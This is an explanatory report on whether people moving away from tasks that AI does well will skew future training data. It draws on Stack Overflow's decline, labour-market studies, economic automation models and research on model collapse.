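# How the Movement of Human Work Toward Tasks AI Does Badly Changes Future Training Data

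## How AI models learn from human work, and the argument for a skewed record

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn mostly from text that people have written. They also learn from examples of people doing tasks and from people's judgements of which answer is better. Much of this material is a by-product of everyday work, and chatbots now do some of that work. If people stop doing the tasks that AI does well, they may write mainly about the tasks it does badly, and later models will train on that writing.

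On 6 August 2012 a user called jclancy asked on Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer site for programmers, how to exit Vim, a text editor that programmers often open by accident. The answer, according to freeCodeCamp's *One out of every 20,000 Stack Overflow visitors*, is to press Escape, type `:q` and press Enter. Quartz's *How to exit the Vim editor?* reported that the question had seven detailed answers and more than a thousand upvotes. By May 2017 the page had received over a million visits, and Stack Overflow's *Helping One Million Developers Exit Vim* (2017) estimated that about 80 people an hour came to it for help at busy times on weekdays.

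A programmer stuck in Vim can now ask a chatbot instead of posting on Stack Overflow. Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026) reports a survey of almost 900 users in which 36% of early-career and 39% of mid-career developers turned to AI first when they had something to learn, though only 1% used AI alone. Techzine's *Stack Overflow in freefall* reports that the site received 3,862 new questions in December 2025, down from more than 200,000 a month in early 2014. The chatbot helps the programmer just as well, but the exchange doesn't add a page to the web where other people can correct the answer or post a better one.

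This hardly matters for Vim, because the 2012 page is still there and the keystrokes still work. Developers also still train models on text from Stack Exchange, the network of sites that includes Stack Overflow. The training mix in *AutoIndexer* (2026), for example, gives a quarter of its weight to a collection of web pages, books, papers, Wikipedia articles and Stack Exchange posts. Any trouble would come with a tool released this year, whose beginners ask a chatbot their questions from the first day.

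### What people contribute to training

From here on, "the human record" means the text, recordings and judgements that people produce and developers can train on. It excludes model output. Developers use it in different ways at different stages of training.

The first stage is pretraining. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model that starts with random parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and trains on large collections of text by predicting each piece from the pieces before it. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually full account of this process, because the institute behind it publishes its data along with its models. The institute pretrained them on up to 5.9 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). According to the weights that *SwaFlow* (2026) lists for the same data mix, about 76% comes from a crawl of the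 web, 14% from scientific PDFs, 7% from code and 0.04% from Wikipedia. People wrote nearly all of this text for reasons other than training a model, such as answering a stranger's question or publishing a result. Pretraining data therefore depends on what people have a reason to write, so a change in their work could change the data.

A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably do what a user asks. Developers help it do so by training it to imitate demonstrations, which are records of people doing tasks. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set the pattern at OpenAI with InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT. They hired 40 contractors after a screening test and had them write good answers to prompts, which produced a training set of about 13,000 prompts. This is tiny compared with the trillions of tokens a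 pretraining set can contain, but it had a large effect when combined with the ranking step described next. The contractors preferred the answers of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the untuned GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

The ranking step uses preference data, which are human judgements of which model answer is better. For each of about 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked several answers. Ouyang and colleagues then trained a reward model to score answers as the contractors would, and used its scores to train the main model to give answers the contractors would like. They specified that these were the "stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly the contractors and the researchers.

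Among the customer prompts in the ranking set, about 46% asked the model to generate text, 12% asked an open question, 11% asked for brainstorming and 4% asked for a summary. One sample prompt asks for a short story about a bear who goes to the beach and makes friends with a seal. In 2022 people were still showing models how to do such tasks, but few companies would now pay a person to write the bear story as an example.

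Developers have since come to rely much less on hand-written answers. Ettinger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on worked examples written by other models, then used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and gets a reward for answers that a program can check. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon recipe that uses about 9 million examples from 17 public datasets and no new human annotation. Several of the datasets contain answers from models such as DeepSeek-R1. Those answers still depend indirectly on human work, since the models that wrote them also trained on human text. But a shortage of new human demonstrations would not stop anyone from running a recipe like this, and an argument that new human data matters has to account for that.

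### Why economists speak of tasks

A job is made up of many tasks, and automation usually takes over only some of them. A bookkeeper may stop typing up invoices but still chase late payers. Counting jobs would miss this change if the bookkeeper stays employed, so economists who study automation count tasks.

*Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models the economy as a range of tasks, each of which goes to whichever is cheaper, labour or capital (here, AI and the computers it runs on). Who does a task therefore depends on wages and the price of computing as well as on what AI can do. In the model, even late in the process, people keep a long tail of tasks that capital could do but at a higher cost.

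In this report, an ordinary task is a common task that current AI does about as well as the people who used to do it, or more cheaply. An AI-resistant task is one that people still do because AI does it badly, costs more, or is not allowed or wanted. AI-resistant tasks need not be difficult. For example, sitting with a sick relative takes no special training, but few people want a machine to do it for them.

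The boundary also moves. Economists once drew it between "routine" tasks, whose rules people can spell out, and non-routine ones, which rely on knowledge that people struggle to put into words. Others drew it around social intelligence. Knight First Amendment Institute's *What will remain for people to do* argues that fixed lines of this kind keep failing as technology improves. This matters for training data because AI may do a task well in two years that it does badly now. People would write about the task until roughly the point where AI takes it over, and then less, so the human record of it may be very good but stop at a certain date.

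### The argument in five premises

The claim that future training data will tilt, and that models will suffer for it, needs five things to be true.

1. People stop doing the tasks that AI does well.
2. Their writing about those tasks, and their demonstrations of them, decline too.
3. New human data therefore tilts toward AI-resistant tasks.
4. Archives, synthetic text (text that a model has written or rewritten and that developers use for training) and purchased data do not make up the loss.
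5. Models then lose ordinary competence, or learn values and preferences that do not represent people in general.

The argument for a skewed record can fail at any step. Bookkeepers might stop typing up invoices but still write about them, because they teach invoicing or check the software's work. The record might also be skewed without causing harm, because older text covers the same tasks.

Parts of the argument date to 1983, when the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating a process leaves people with the hardest of the remaining tasks and erodes, through disuse, the skills they need for them, as *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) recounts. Bainbridge was concerned with the people supervising the machines. The extension to training data is recent, and del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024) come closest to making it in *Large language models reduce public knowledge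 sharing on online Q&A platforms*. They found that activity on Stack Overflow fell 25% relative to comparable sites within six months of ChatGPT's release. They warned that chatbots displace the behaviour that produced their own training data, and doubted that model-written text could replace that data.

Their claim is mainly about quantity. There is less evidence about the mix, and the findings differ. *From Competition to Collaboration* (2026) cites research that found Stack Overflow contributions fell while the remaining questions got harder. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) reports no drop in requests for informational help on Reddit.

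The nearest formal theory is also about quantity. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, model a community whose members need two kinds of knowledge to make good decisions. One is general, such as how shares and bonds work. The other is about their own situation, such as how much risk they can bear. Someone who studies their own investment problem learns about their situation and also adds a little to the community's general knowledge. When an AI adviser supplies the personal knowledge, people have less reason to study, so they study less and add less to general knowledge.

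Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, boil the dynamics down to one line:

G′ = (1 − δ)G + λe

Here G is the stock of general knowledge now and G′ is the stock in the next period. A share δ of the stock goes out of date each period, e is people's average effort, and λ is how much public knowledge a unit of effort yields. The stock settles where losses equal additions, at G = λe/δ, so if effort halves and stays there, the stock eventually halves too. In the full model the stock can fall further, because a smaller stock makes effort less rewarding and people cut it again. If AI is accurate enough and people respond strongly enough to it, general knowledge falls to zero. When Acemoglu and colleagues add synthetic data to the model, general knowledge stops falling before it reaches zero, but the same erosion occurs unless synthetic data is a perfect substitute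 for human data.

A great deal hangs on how sharply people cut their effort as AI improves, and as Kallel and El Louadi point out, the original paper does not estimate this. They raise two further objections. People may turn the freed effort to harder problems and share what they learn, in which case public knowledge could even grow. And questions that vanish from a forum may have moved to private chats, where outsiders cannot count them. (The company running the chatbot can, so for that company the human half of the conversation is not lost.)

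The objection about freed effort weakens Acemoglu and colleagues' argument but not the argument for a skewed record. If people move to harder problems and write about them, the shared stock of knowledge in the formal model is safe, but the mix of tasks in new human writing tilts about as far as it can toward those problems. The model can't represent this tilt because its single stock of "general knowledge" can only rise or fall.

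Farboodi and colleagues keep a separate stock of data for each task. They assume that every unit of a task adds to that task's data, whether a person or a machine did the work. An automated task therefore goes on generating data, and may generate it faster than before. This seems to contradict the argument for a skewed record only because the two count different things. A chatbot that handles ten thousand customer complaints leaves behind ten thousand conversations in which it wrote the replies. Farboodi and colleagues would count those conversations as data, but they add little to the human record beyond the complaints. The fourth premise addresses whether such conversations can serve the same purpose in training as human work.

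Companies can also buy human data. *No Last Mile* (Ansari, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) treats paid data work as a permanent part of the economy, and its calibration puts this work at 5–7% of labour in the long run. If that is right, developers will not run short of human input. But the work it describes consists of evaluation, auditing, handling exceptions and scoring answers against rubrics (written lists of criteria), with new edge cases sustaining demand. Buyers will presumably pay most for the cases that models get wrong, so purchases could restore the volume of human data while skewing it further toward those cases. Suitable people may also become scarce. VentureBeat's *The enterprise risk nobody is modeling* argues that companies are replacing the experts whose judgement AI still needs.

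The last premise, at least the part about competence, depends heavily on how far learning carries over from one kind of task to another. Farboodi and colleagues include these spillovers in their model but leave the strength open because researchers disagree about it. Strong spillovers would make a skewed record fairly harmless, because an AI model trained on people's fixes for a thousand obscure bugs may need few examples of simple ones.

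Some developers even skew their training data on purpose. For reinforcement learning, Chang and colleagues remove prompts that the model already solves and, in most stages, prompts that it never solves, so that training concentrates on examples it can learn from. Their finished model beat the official release built on the same base on every benchmark they reported except creative writing, where it won 53.0% of comparisons and the official release won 60.3%. The two models differ in too many other ways to attribute the creative writing result to the filter, and filtering prompts is not the same as a change in what people write. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a model needs to keep training on tasks it can already do.

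### Skew, volume, flow and stock

Skew means a change in the mix of tasks in the human record, which is different from a fall in volume. If programmers posted a quarter fewer questions of every kind, volume would fall without any skew. A change in what people add each year (the flow) also does not mean an equal change in everything accumulated so far (the stock).

An example with invented numbers shows how much these can differ. Suppose people spend 70 hours on ordinary tasks and 30 on AI-resistant ones, and write one unit of text per hour. Automation then removes 63 of the 70 ordinary hours. The result depends on how people use the freed hours.

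| Invented case | Ordinary text | AI-resistant text | Total | AI-resistant share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A year before automation | 70 | 30 | 100 | 30% |
| A year after, if freed hours go to AI-resistant tasks that people write about | 7 | 93 | 100 | 93% |
| A year after, if freed hours go to work that leaves no text | 7 | 30 | 37 | 81% |
| Ten years at the old mix plus one year at 93% | 707 | 393 | 1,100 | 36% |

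When people write about their new work, 93% of new human text concerns AI-resistant tasks and the total volume does not change. When the new work leaves no text, the share is 81% and the total volume falls by 63%. Measuring only the share would hide the difference in how much text on AI-resistant tasks a developer gets. In the first case, the developer gets three times as much as before. In the second, the amount is unchanged, and the share rises only because most of the text on other tasks has disappeared.

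The stock changes much more slowly. After ten years at the old mix and one year at 93%, it is still 64% ordinary text. At that rate, ordinary text falls below half of the stock in the fifth year after automation. If the freed hours produce no text, this takes until the eighteenth year, because much less new text is added each year. In both cases, the amount of ordinary text still grows by 7 units a year.

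One unit of text per hour is a crude assumption, but the result does not depend on it much. Suppose AI-resistant work leaves only half a unit per hour, perhaps because more of it is confidential or physical. If the freed hours go to such work, the AI-resistant share of new text still rises from 18% to 87%, while the volume of new text falls by 37%. The result depends more on the assumption that automation removes 63 of the 70 hours. If it removed only 7, and the freed hours went to AI-resistant work that left one unit of text per hour, the AI-resistant share would rise from 30% to 37%, which would be little cause for concern.

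Whether a developer should worry about the flow of new text or the stock of existing text depends on how fast text goes stale. Farboodi and colleagues assume that data never loses its value, which is nearly true of instructions for exiting Vim. Ansari and colleagues assume that what AI systems gain from human data wears off as tasks and standards change, which seems more accurate for tax rules or a software library with a new version every year. If text were useless after three years, the usable record would match the new mix within three years, however large the archive.

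This kind of skew is easy to confuse with model collapse, the loss of rare content and accuracy when models train repeatedly on model output. *A Tale of Tails* (2024) describes two causes of collapse: any finite sample of text misses some unlikely items, and no model is flexible enough to fit the true pattern exactly. When the next model trains on the output, both errors carry over and new ones are added, so unusual content fades out first. *Technohybridism* (2026) cites research in which collapse does not occur if synthetic data accumulates alongside real data instead of replacing it. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) lists several studies in which keeping the older data prevented complete collapse.

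The skew described here differs from model collapse, in which rare content disappears from what models write. Here, common content becomes scarcer in what people write, which could happen even if no developer ever trained on model output. The two effects could partly cancel out, because synthetic text best preserves the common content that human text would be losing. So the experiments on model collapse do not by themselves show that synthetic text would fail to fill this gap. Keeping old human text helps in both cases, but with a skewed record it stops helping sooner on tasks whose right answers keep changing.

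## Whether people are leaving automated tasks and whether their writing follows

In the invented example, 63 of every 70 hours that people spent on ordinary tasks disappeared. Employment figures show no change that large so far. The clearest movement is among workers in their early twenties, and economists disagree about how much of it AI has caused.

### Jobs

*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American firms. It follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in any month. It sorts occupations into five groups by how susceptible their tasks are to automation by a language model, and compares the groups' employment growth since November 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

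Across all ages, employment grew by about 6% in the whole sample and by about 4% in the most exposed group, which is a small difference. The past year looks slightly worse. Nela Richardson of ADP Research reports that employment in highly exposed occupations fell by 0.2% in the year to June 2026, while employment in the least exposed occupations grew by 0.6%.

The gap is much wider among workers aged 22 to 25. Their employment fell about 11% in the two most exposed occupation groups and grew about 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed groups is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others, compared with 15% lower a year earlier. Firms hired fewer of them but did not dismiss them faster. The effect on total hours is still small. This age group makes up less than a tenth of the sample, and 57% of it worked in the exposed occupations at the start,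 so the missing jobs come to roughly 1% of the workforce.

The best evidence that AI is responsible comes from how people use it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used data on conversations with Claude to separate occupations where users mostly hand tasks over from those where they mostly get help with them. Each standard deviation increase in handing tasks over was associated with about 10 percentage points lower employment growth among 22-to-25-year-olds. Getting help was associated with no such decline, and with slightly faster growth for workers over 40. Higher interest rates would not obviously produce this pattern.

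There are two reasons for caution, though. Controlling for education cuts the gap between the most and least exposed young workers from 18 percentage points to 9, and the smaller figure is only marginally significant. Something else might be hurting graduates, or AI might be best at what schools teach, in which case the control removes part of AI's effect. A more serious problem is that the gap almost disappears in national data. Between 2022 and 2024 it was 13 points in the ADP sample but 2 points in the American Community Survey, where the confidence interval includes zero.

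Other studies have had mixed results. A brief from SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, cites research that found similar effects on the hiring of young workers in the US and the UK. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in unemployment among American graduates aged 22 to 25 in the summer of 2026, relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. Counting those who wanted a job but were not searching for one did not change the result. These findings are compatible with the payroll data, because a graduate who fails to get a programming job and takes one in a shop is not unemployed. But that person is no longer programming, which is what matters for training data.

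Few people report losing a job to AI. In a survey of 1,250 American workers by the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon, described in SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026), about 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023. About 6% said they had landed a job that did not exist before AI. Freelancers should be affected sooner than employees, since a client can just not post the next job. *Who Is AI Replacing?*, by Demirci, Hannane and Zhu, found that after ChatGPT's release, posts for writing and coding jobs on a large freelance platform fell by 21% relative to posts for more manual work.

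The strongest evidence against a large effect comes from Denmark. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations, including accountants, teachers and software developers, and linked their answers to government records. They compared changes in earnings and hours between chatbot users and similar non-users. Two years after ChatGPT's release, the difference was about zero, and they could rule out average effects larger than 2%. Employment of young workers in exposed occupations fell in Denmark too, but no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at others.

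This last finding is hard to reconcile with the simplest explanation, that firms adopt AI and then stop hiring juniors. It isn't conclusive, because a firm might also stop hiring in anticipation of better AI or because its competitors have cut their prices. The records also end in December 2024, when AI could do much less than it can now. Still, on current evidence the first premise is true mainly of new entrants and freelancers. Most people who did ordinary tasks in 2022 still have the same kind of job.

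### Tasks within a job

People can also leave a task without leaving their job. In the Danish survey, 85% of chatbot users said they put the time they saved into other job tasks. About 8% of users had taken on new tasks because of chatbots. That share was about 17% at workplaces that actively promoted chatbots. The new tasks included drafting with a chatbot, reviewing its output for quality or legal compliance, and writing policies on how colleagues may use it.

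It is less clear that the overall mix of tasks has changed. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) cites an experiment in which workers with access to Microsoft's Copilot, an AI assistant built into Office, spent less time on email but did the same number and mix of tasks as before. By contrast, *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) argues that the gains so far have been shorter hours and a different mix of tasks. Hours that people stop working produce no text, so the effect on training data depends partly on which finding is more typical.

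The email result may be more important for training data than any of the employment figures. If Copilot saved time by drafting messages, workers kept their jobs and tasks but wrote less. There is reason to expect this to be common, because *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) cites research finding that writing is the main thing people use ChatGPT for at work. If a bookkeeper still chases late payers but has a chatbot write the reminders, the payroll record doesn't change and a survey of tasks might not either, but a person no longer writes the reminders.

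So the second premise can come true without the first, and the reverse is also possible. Someone who no longer writes reminders may have to write the company's rules for them, such as when to threaten legal action and which customers to treat gently. This is new human writing about an ordinary task, but it consists of instructions and exceptions, and a model can't learn from it what a few thousand actual reminders look like.

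### From doing to checking

Bainbridge's 1983 paper, *Ironies of Automation*, described this kind of change in industries such as chemicals and steel, where operators supervise a continuous process from a control room. Operators were left with the tasks that designers could not work out how to automate, which nobody had planned as a job. They mostly had to watch the system and take over when it failed, but they no longer got the practice at running it by hand that taking over requires. Bainbridge also pointed out that the first people to supervise automated plants had previously run them manually, so the plants were relying on skills that the next generation of operators would have no chance to acquire.

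Software is a fairly close parallel. Experienced engineers who review AI-written code learned to spot mistakes by writing code and making their own. If firms hire fewer juniors, and those juniors mostly supervise AI from their first day, it is unclear where the next generation of reviewers will learn to spot mistakes.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* finds a shift from doing work to checking it in experiments, but barely any in field data on labour. The Danish figures on new tasks are some of the most direct field evidence, and only some of those tasks involve checking.

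The evidence that people lose skill is also thin. After one group of hospitals introduced AI assistance for colonoscopy, experienced doctors working without it found precancerous growths in 22.4% of procedures, down from 28.4% before. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* recounts critics' objections that the study covered only 19 doctors and that the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection. The number of growths found per procedure also did not fall significantly, although a loss of skill would probably have reduced it. Better evidence from aviation shows that pilots who rely on automation largely keep their ability to fly by hand, but get worse at keeping track of the situation and working out what has gone wrong.

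Checking work requires those abilities. A reviewer who misses an error adds an approval of the flawed work to the human record, and a model trained on that approval learns that the error is acceptable.

### What the remaining work leaves behind

If people do move to AI-resistant tasks, whether the human record shifts toward those tasks depends on how much of that work people write down, which varies widely.

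A plumber finds a leak by sound and touch, fixes it and leaves only an invoice. Some plumbers film repairs for YouTube, but most repairs leave no record that could teach someone else the job. If a million office workers retrained as plumbers, there would be far less new text about office work and hardly any more about plumbing.

Nurses write more than plumbers because they write notes on every patient every shift. But the notes are brief and formulaic, and they leave out much of the skill, such as noticing that a patient looks worse than an hour ago. Medical confidentiality also keeps most of these notes from AI developers. Software can increasingly draft them from a recording, so AI could take over the writing while nurses keep doing the rest of the job.

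Litigation comes closest to supporting the argument that the written record will tilt toward work AI does badly. It produces long documents about difficult disputes, and courts publish many of them. If most AI-resistant work were like this, the tilt would be strong. But the most useful parts of a litigator's work may be missing from the record. Conversations about strategy are confidential, many cases settle without a public explanation, and AI may have drafted the brief that reaches the court. The filed brief doesn't show what the lawyer contributed, such as a decision to drop the weaker of two arguments.

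An engineer reviewing AI code leaves a record of judgements. The AI system may produce two thousand lines, and the engineer may respond with three comments and an approval. One comment might say that the program fails when a list is empty. The comment is short but unusually informative, because it identifies a mistake that the finished code no longer contains. If the project is open source, anyone can train on the comment. Otherwise, only the company and those it shares the data with can.

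Only the litigator's case clearly fits the idea that the written record will fill with work AI does badly. The plumber's case, and to a large extent the nurse's, suggests instead that text about ordinary tasks disappears and little replaces it, as in the invented example where the freed hours left no text.

The gap may be the more typical outcome, because language models learned from text and so should be weakest where people have written least. De Freitas, Israeli and colleagues (2026), in *Innovating with Generative AI*, make this point about product design. Some of the most original ideas come from users who build their own solutions because no existing product meets their extreme needs. Their knowledge comes from practice rather than language, so it is probably hard for an AI system trained on text to replace.

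The payroll study roughly tests the same idea. Brynjolfsson and colleagues scored occupations on codified knowledge, which people can teach from textbooks and written procedures, and on tacit knowledge, which they pick up through experience. Entry-level employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, while employment of mid-career and senior workers grew faster in those that rely on tacit knowledge. Only the second pattern remains significant after controlling for education. If that pattern continues, employment will shift toward work that relies on the knowledge people find hardest to write down.

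This could change, because tacit work can leave records other than writing. Researchers already train AI on video of surgery, and some employers have begun to collect data on how their staff work.

### A model in which every task leaves data

In the economic model of Farboodi and colleagues, by contrast, all work produces data, whether a person or a machine does it. The details of the model show how far automation would go and what human data would remain.

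The model places tasks on a line from 0 to 1, from those that suit AI best to those that suit it worst. People are equally productive at all of them. AI's productivity at task i depends on the data available for that task:

AI productivity at task i = fᵢ × Dᵢ^η

Here Dᵢ is the stock of data about the task, and fᵢ is a constant that measures how well AI can use those data. The exponent η (eta) lies between 0 and 1, so each addition of data helps less than the one before. At η = 0.2, the value in the paper's simulations, doubling the data raises AI's productivity by about 15%.

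Data then accumulates as a by-product of production:

Dᵢ now = Dᵢ at the start + all output of task i since then

The automation boundary is the point on the line where AI and people cost the same per unit of output. AI does the tasks below it and people do those above. How far the boundary moves depends on η and on σ (sigma), the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily the output of one task can replace that of another. If one task's output becomes 1% more expensive relative to another's, buyers use about σ% less of it relative to the other. For plumbing and wiring, σ is low because extra wiring in a house can't replace missing pipes.

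When σ ≤ 1/η, AI eventually takes over practically every task. If tasks are hard to substitute for one another, the economy needs all of them, so computing power goes disproportionately to the automated tasks with the least data. Producing more of them generates more data, and AI then automates further tasks. If tasks are somewhat easier to substitute, computing power favours the data-rich tasks, but diminishing returns keep them from getting too far ahead of the others.

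When σ > 1/η (σ above 5 in the simulations), diminishing returns are too weak to stop tasks with a lot of data from pulling ahead. Those tasks attract more computing power, produce more output and gain still more data. If tasks differ enough in how well AI can use their data, some are never automated, and the set of automated tasks can even shrink. This result assumes that data about one task is useless for every other. If every task can instead benefit from every other task's data, directly or through a chain of other tasks, full automation follows whatever the values of σ and η.

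Full automation can still take a very long time. When σ < 1/η and the amount of computing capital is fixed, the share of tasks left to people eventually falls in proportion to t^(−η/(1−η)), where t is time. At η = 0.2 the exponent is −1/4, so the human share halves each time t grows about 16-fold. If people still did 10% of tasks after 20 years, they would do about 5% after 320. People would therefore keep producing some data for a long time, though about fewer and fewer tasks.

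Farboodi and colleagues do not count human-made data separately, but their equations imply how much there would be. The model has no unemployment, and people are equally productive at every task, so their total output never changes. If each unit of output leaves a unit of data, the yearly flow of human data is also constant, but all of it concerns tasks that AI has not automated. Once AI does half of the tasks, each remaining task gets twice as much human work as it would if people did everything. When AI does 90%, each gets ten times as much.

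The gap also appears under a different reading of fᵢ. Farboodi and colleagues note that fᵢ can stand for how much data a unit of work leaves, instead of how well AI uses that data. Tasks with a low fᵢ are the last to be automated, so people end up doing the work that leaves the least data. At η = 0.2, halving fᵢ is equivalent to cutting the data from each unit of work to 1/32 of its original amount. Under this reading, the record of human work becomes both narrower and smaller.

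None of this slows automation in the model, because machines keep supplying data about the tasks they have taken over. How realistic that assumption is depends on what the machines record. It fits self-driving cars, Farboodi and colleagues' example, well. The car records the road, what it did and what happened next, so a bad decision shows up as a near miss whether or not a person was driving. But when a chatbot writes a payment reminder, the conversation contains only the letter, and the company's accounts show whether the customer paid. A company that links the two can learn which letters work, and it hardly matters that no person wrote them. Without that link, the letter mostly repeats what the chatbot had already learned, and the loss of human reminders matters to the extent that machine-written ones are worse to learn from.

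## What programmers still ask in public

The third premise is that a growing share of new human data comes from tasks AI does badly. Stack Overflow is the best place to check this, because every question there is public, dated and labelled by subject. Researchers broadly agree that familiar questions have declined faster than unusual ones, and the longest study finds that easy questions have declined faster than hard ones. But hard questions have become scarce too, because the site has lost nearly all its traffic.

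### A decline with several causes

New questions on Stack Overflow fell about 98%, from more than 200,000 a month in early 2014 to 3,862 in December 2025. ChatGPT cannot have caused the whole decline, because the monthly count had already fallen roughly 40% from its peak before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. According to the data in *Stack Overflow Is Not Dead Yet* (2025), users posted about 120,000 questions a month in the year to May 2022. Views and scores per question were falling too. The paper also cites research on the site's reputation for being unwelcoming to newcomers, and on hostile answers that made it harder to keep less experienced users.

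To separate ChatGPT's effect from this older decline, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues compared Stack Overflow with four sites whose users had less reason to switch to ChatGPT. Two were its Russian-language version and Segmentfault, a Chinese equivalent, because OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in Russia or China. The other two cover university-level and research-level mathematics, which early ChatGPT did badly. The 25% fall they reported is how far Stack Overflow had dropped relative to these sites by late April 2023. The relative fall averaged 15% over the six months after ChatGPT's release. For questions alone it averaged 10% and was only weakly significant, so answers must have fallen by more.

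This comparison controls for anything that affected all five sites, but *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* points out that it can't control for something that affected only Stack Overflow.

Estimates of how much AI contributed to the later fall depend heavily on which earlier trend is projected forward. In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) projected the trend from the two years before ChatGPT's release. By November 2025, questions about 30 programming languages were about 80% below that projection. The whole site was then receiving fewer than 4,000 questions a month, which implies a projection of very roughly 20,000, so on this trend the site would have lost most of its questions even without ChatGPT.

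AI accounts for a large fall on either trend, and for a larger one on the slower decline that del Rio-Chanona and colleagues measured from 2016 to 2022. The combined number of questions and answers fell from about 110,000 a week to 60,000 over that period, or by about 7,000 a year. At that pace it would have reached 40,000 in late 2025, but it fell to that level by mid-2023.

### Familiar questions left first

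The mix of questions seems to have changed as their number fell, since posting declined more for some programming languages than for others. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that posts about Python and JavaScript fell more than average. Across 69 languages, posting tended to fall more for those with more projects on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code (the correlation was −0.45). ChatGPT was trained partly on GitHub, so posting seems to have fallen fastest for the languages with the most training data.

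Knowledge at Wharton describes a more direct test in a working paper by Neha Sharma and Simin Li, who analysed about 9.3 million questions from 2018 to 2023. They counted a question as novel if its subject tags had never appeared together before. After ChatGPT's release, the number of questions with familiar tag combinations fell by 13.4%, or 10,669 a month, while the number of novel questions rose by 3.9%, or 1,672 a month. Seven months after the release, novel questions made up 40.9% of posts, the highest share between 2020 and 2023.

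The percentages and monthly counts together imply about 80,000 familiar and 43,000 novel questions a month beforehand, so the novel share was already about 35%. They also imply that about four-fifths of the average rise in that share came from the loss of familiar questions, and only a fifth from extra novel ones.

A question with a new combination of tags isn't necessarily harder. A beginner who can't install a library that came out last week may be the first person to pair its tag with another. For example, Han and colleagues report that the tag for OpenAI's programming interface grew from 0.008% of the total to 0.150% after ChatGPT's release, and the basic questions with that tag were about things like reading files and setting up software. An AI model may fail at such questions simply because its training data is older than the tool.

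Sharma and Li's result shows a shift toward subjects that nobody had yet written about. This shift matters for training data whether or not the questions are hard. It also suggests that some of the questions people still ask in public are difficult for AI only until the next model comes out.

### Are the remaining questions harder?

*Stack Overflow Is Not Dead Yet* tested difficulty more directly, using about six million posts. It compared the six months before and after ChatGPT's release with the same months a year earlier. The average question grew from about 39 lines to 43.5 by May 2023, and the code samples in questions also got longer. To estimate difficulty, the researchers trained a classifier on 2,360 exercises from LeetCode, a practice site for programming job interviews that labels each exercise easy, medium or hard.

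The changes were small compared with the ordinary variation between questions. Question length rose by about 6% of a standard deviation. The estimated probability that a question was of medium difficulty rose by 4% of a standard deviation for Python, 7% for web programming and 11% for Java. If these probabilities followed a bell curve, the Java increase would put the average new question above about 54% of the old ones, instead of 50%. The estimated probability that a question was hard did not change consistently.

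The classifier is also a weak measure of difficulty. It was trained on LeetCode exercises, which are self-contained puzzles, whereas people on Stack Overflow often want to know why their own program is broken. It did very well on LeetCode exercises that the researchers had held back from training, but that test may have been too easy. Each exercise appeared in four programming languages, so if versions of the same exercise ended up in both the training and test sets, the classifier could have recognised the exercise instead of judging its difficulty.

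Han and colleagues found a much larger shift over three years. Four trained people labelled 324 questions about Python as basic, intermediate or advanced. The researchers used the 124 on which all four agreed to check a language model, which then labelled 54,600 questions. Basic questions fell from about 33% before ChatGPT to 6.7% in November 2025, while advanced questions rose from 15% to 53.8%.

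Timing probably explains part of the gap between the two studies. In early 2023 many programmers had not yet switched, and ChatGPT still made many mistakes on anything complicated. But the size of the later shift is uncertain. The four people disagreed on 200 of the 324 questions, so the categories are hard to tell apart, and the check covered only the clear cases. The language model might also label a question difficult because it is long and polished, and people can now use a chatbot to polish their questions.

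Han and colleagues counted the decision points, such as branches and loops, in the code that people included with their questions, which requires no such judgement. Across 13 languages, the count was about 4.9% above its earlier trend by November 2025, a much smaller change than in the labels. Both measures point toward harder questions, but the code does not support a shift as large as the labels suggest.

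Their estimates don't establish their further claim that easy questions disappeared mainly from subjects with plenty of existing data. After ChatGPT's release, the weekly trend in the share of basic questions worsened by 0.13 percentage points for the most common fifth of tags and by 0.11 points for the rarest fifth. Only the first change is statistically significant, but the rarest tags make up only 0.2% of tag use, so the estimate for them is bound to be noisy. Easy questions may well have disappeared at a similar rate from common and rare subjects. That would be worse for training, because the archive holds few easy questions about rare subjects.

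### Votes and experience

Some evidence seems to contradict a selective loss. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found little change in the votes that posts received, and concluded that ChatGPT was not just displacing poor or beginner-level posts. But votes are a poor guide to difficulty, since readers vote for what they find useful. The question about how to exit Vim is very basic and has more than a thousand upvotes. The researchers acknowledged that people might be posting harder questions without any change in votes.

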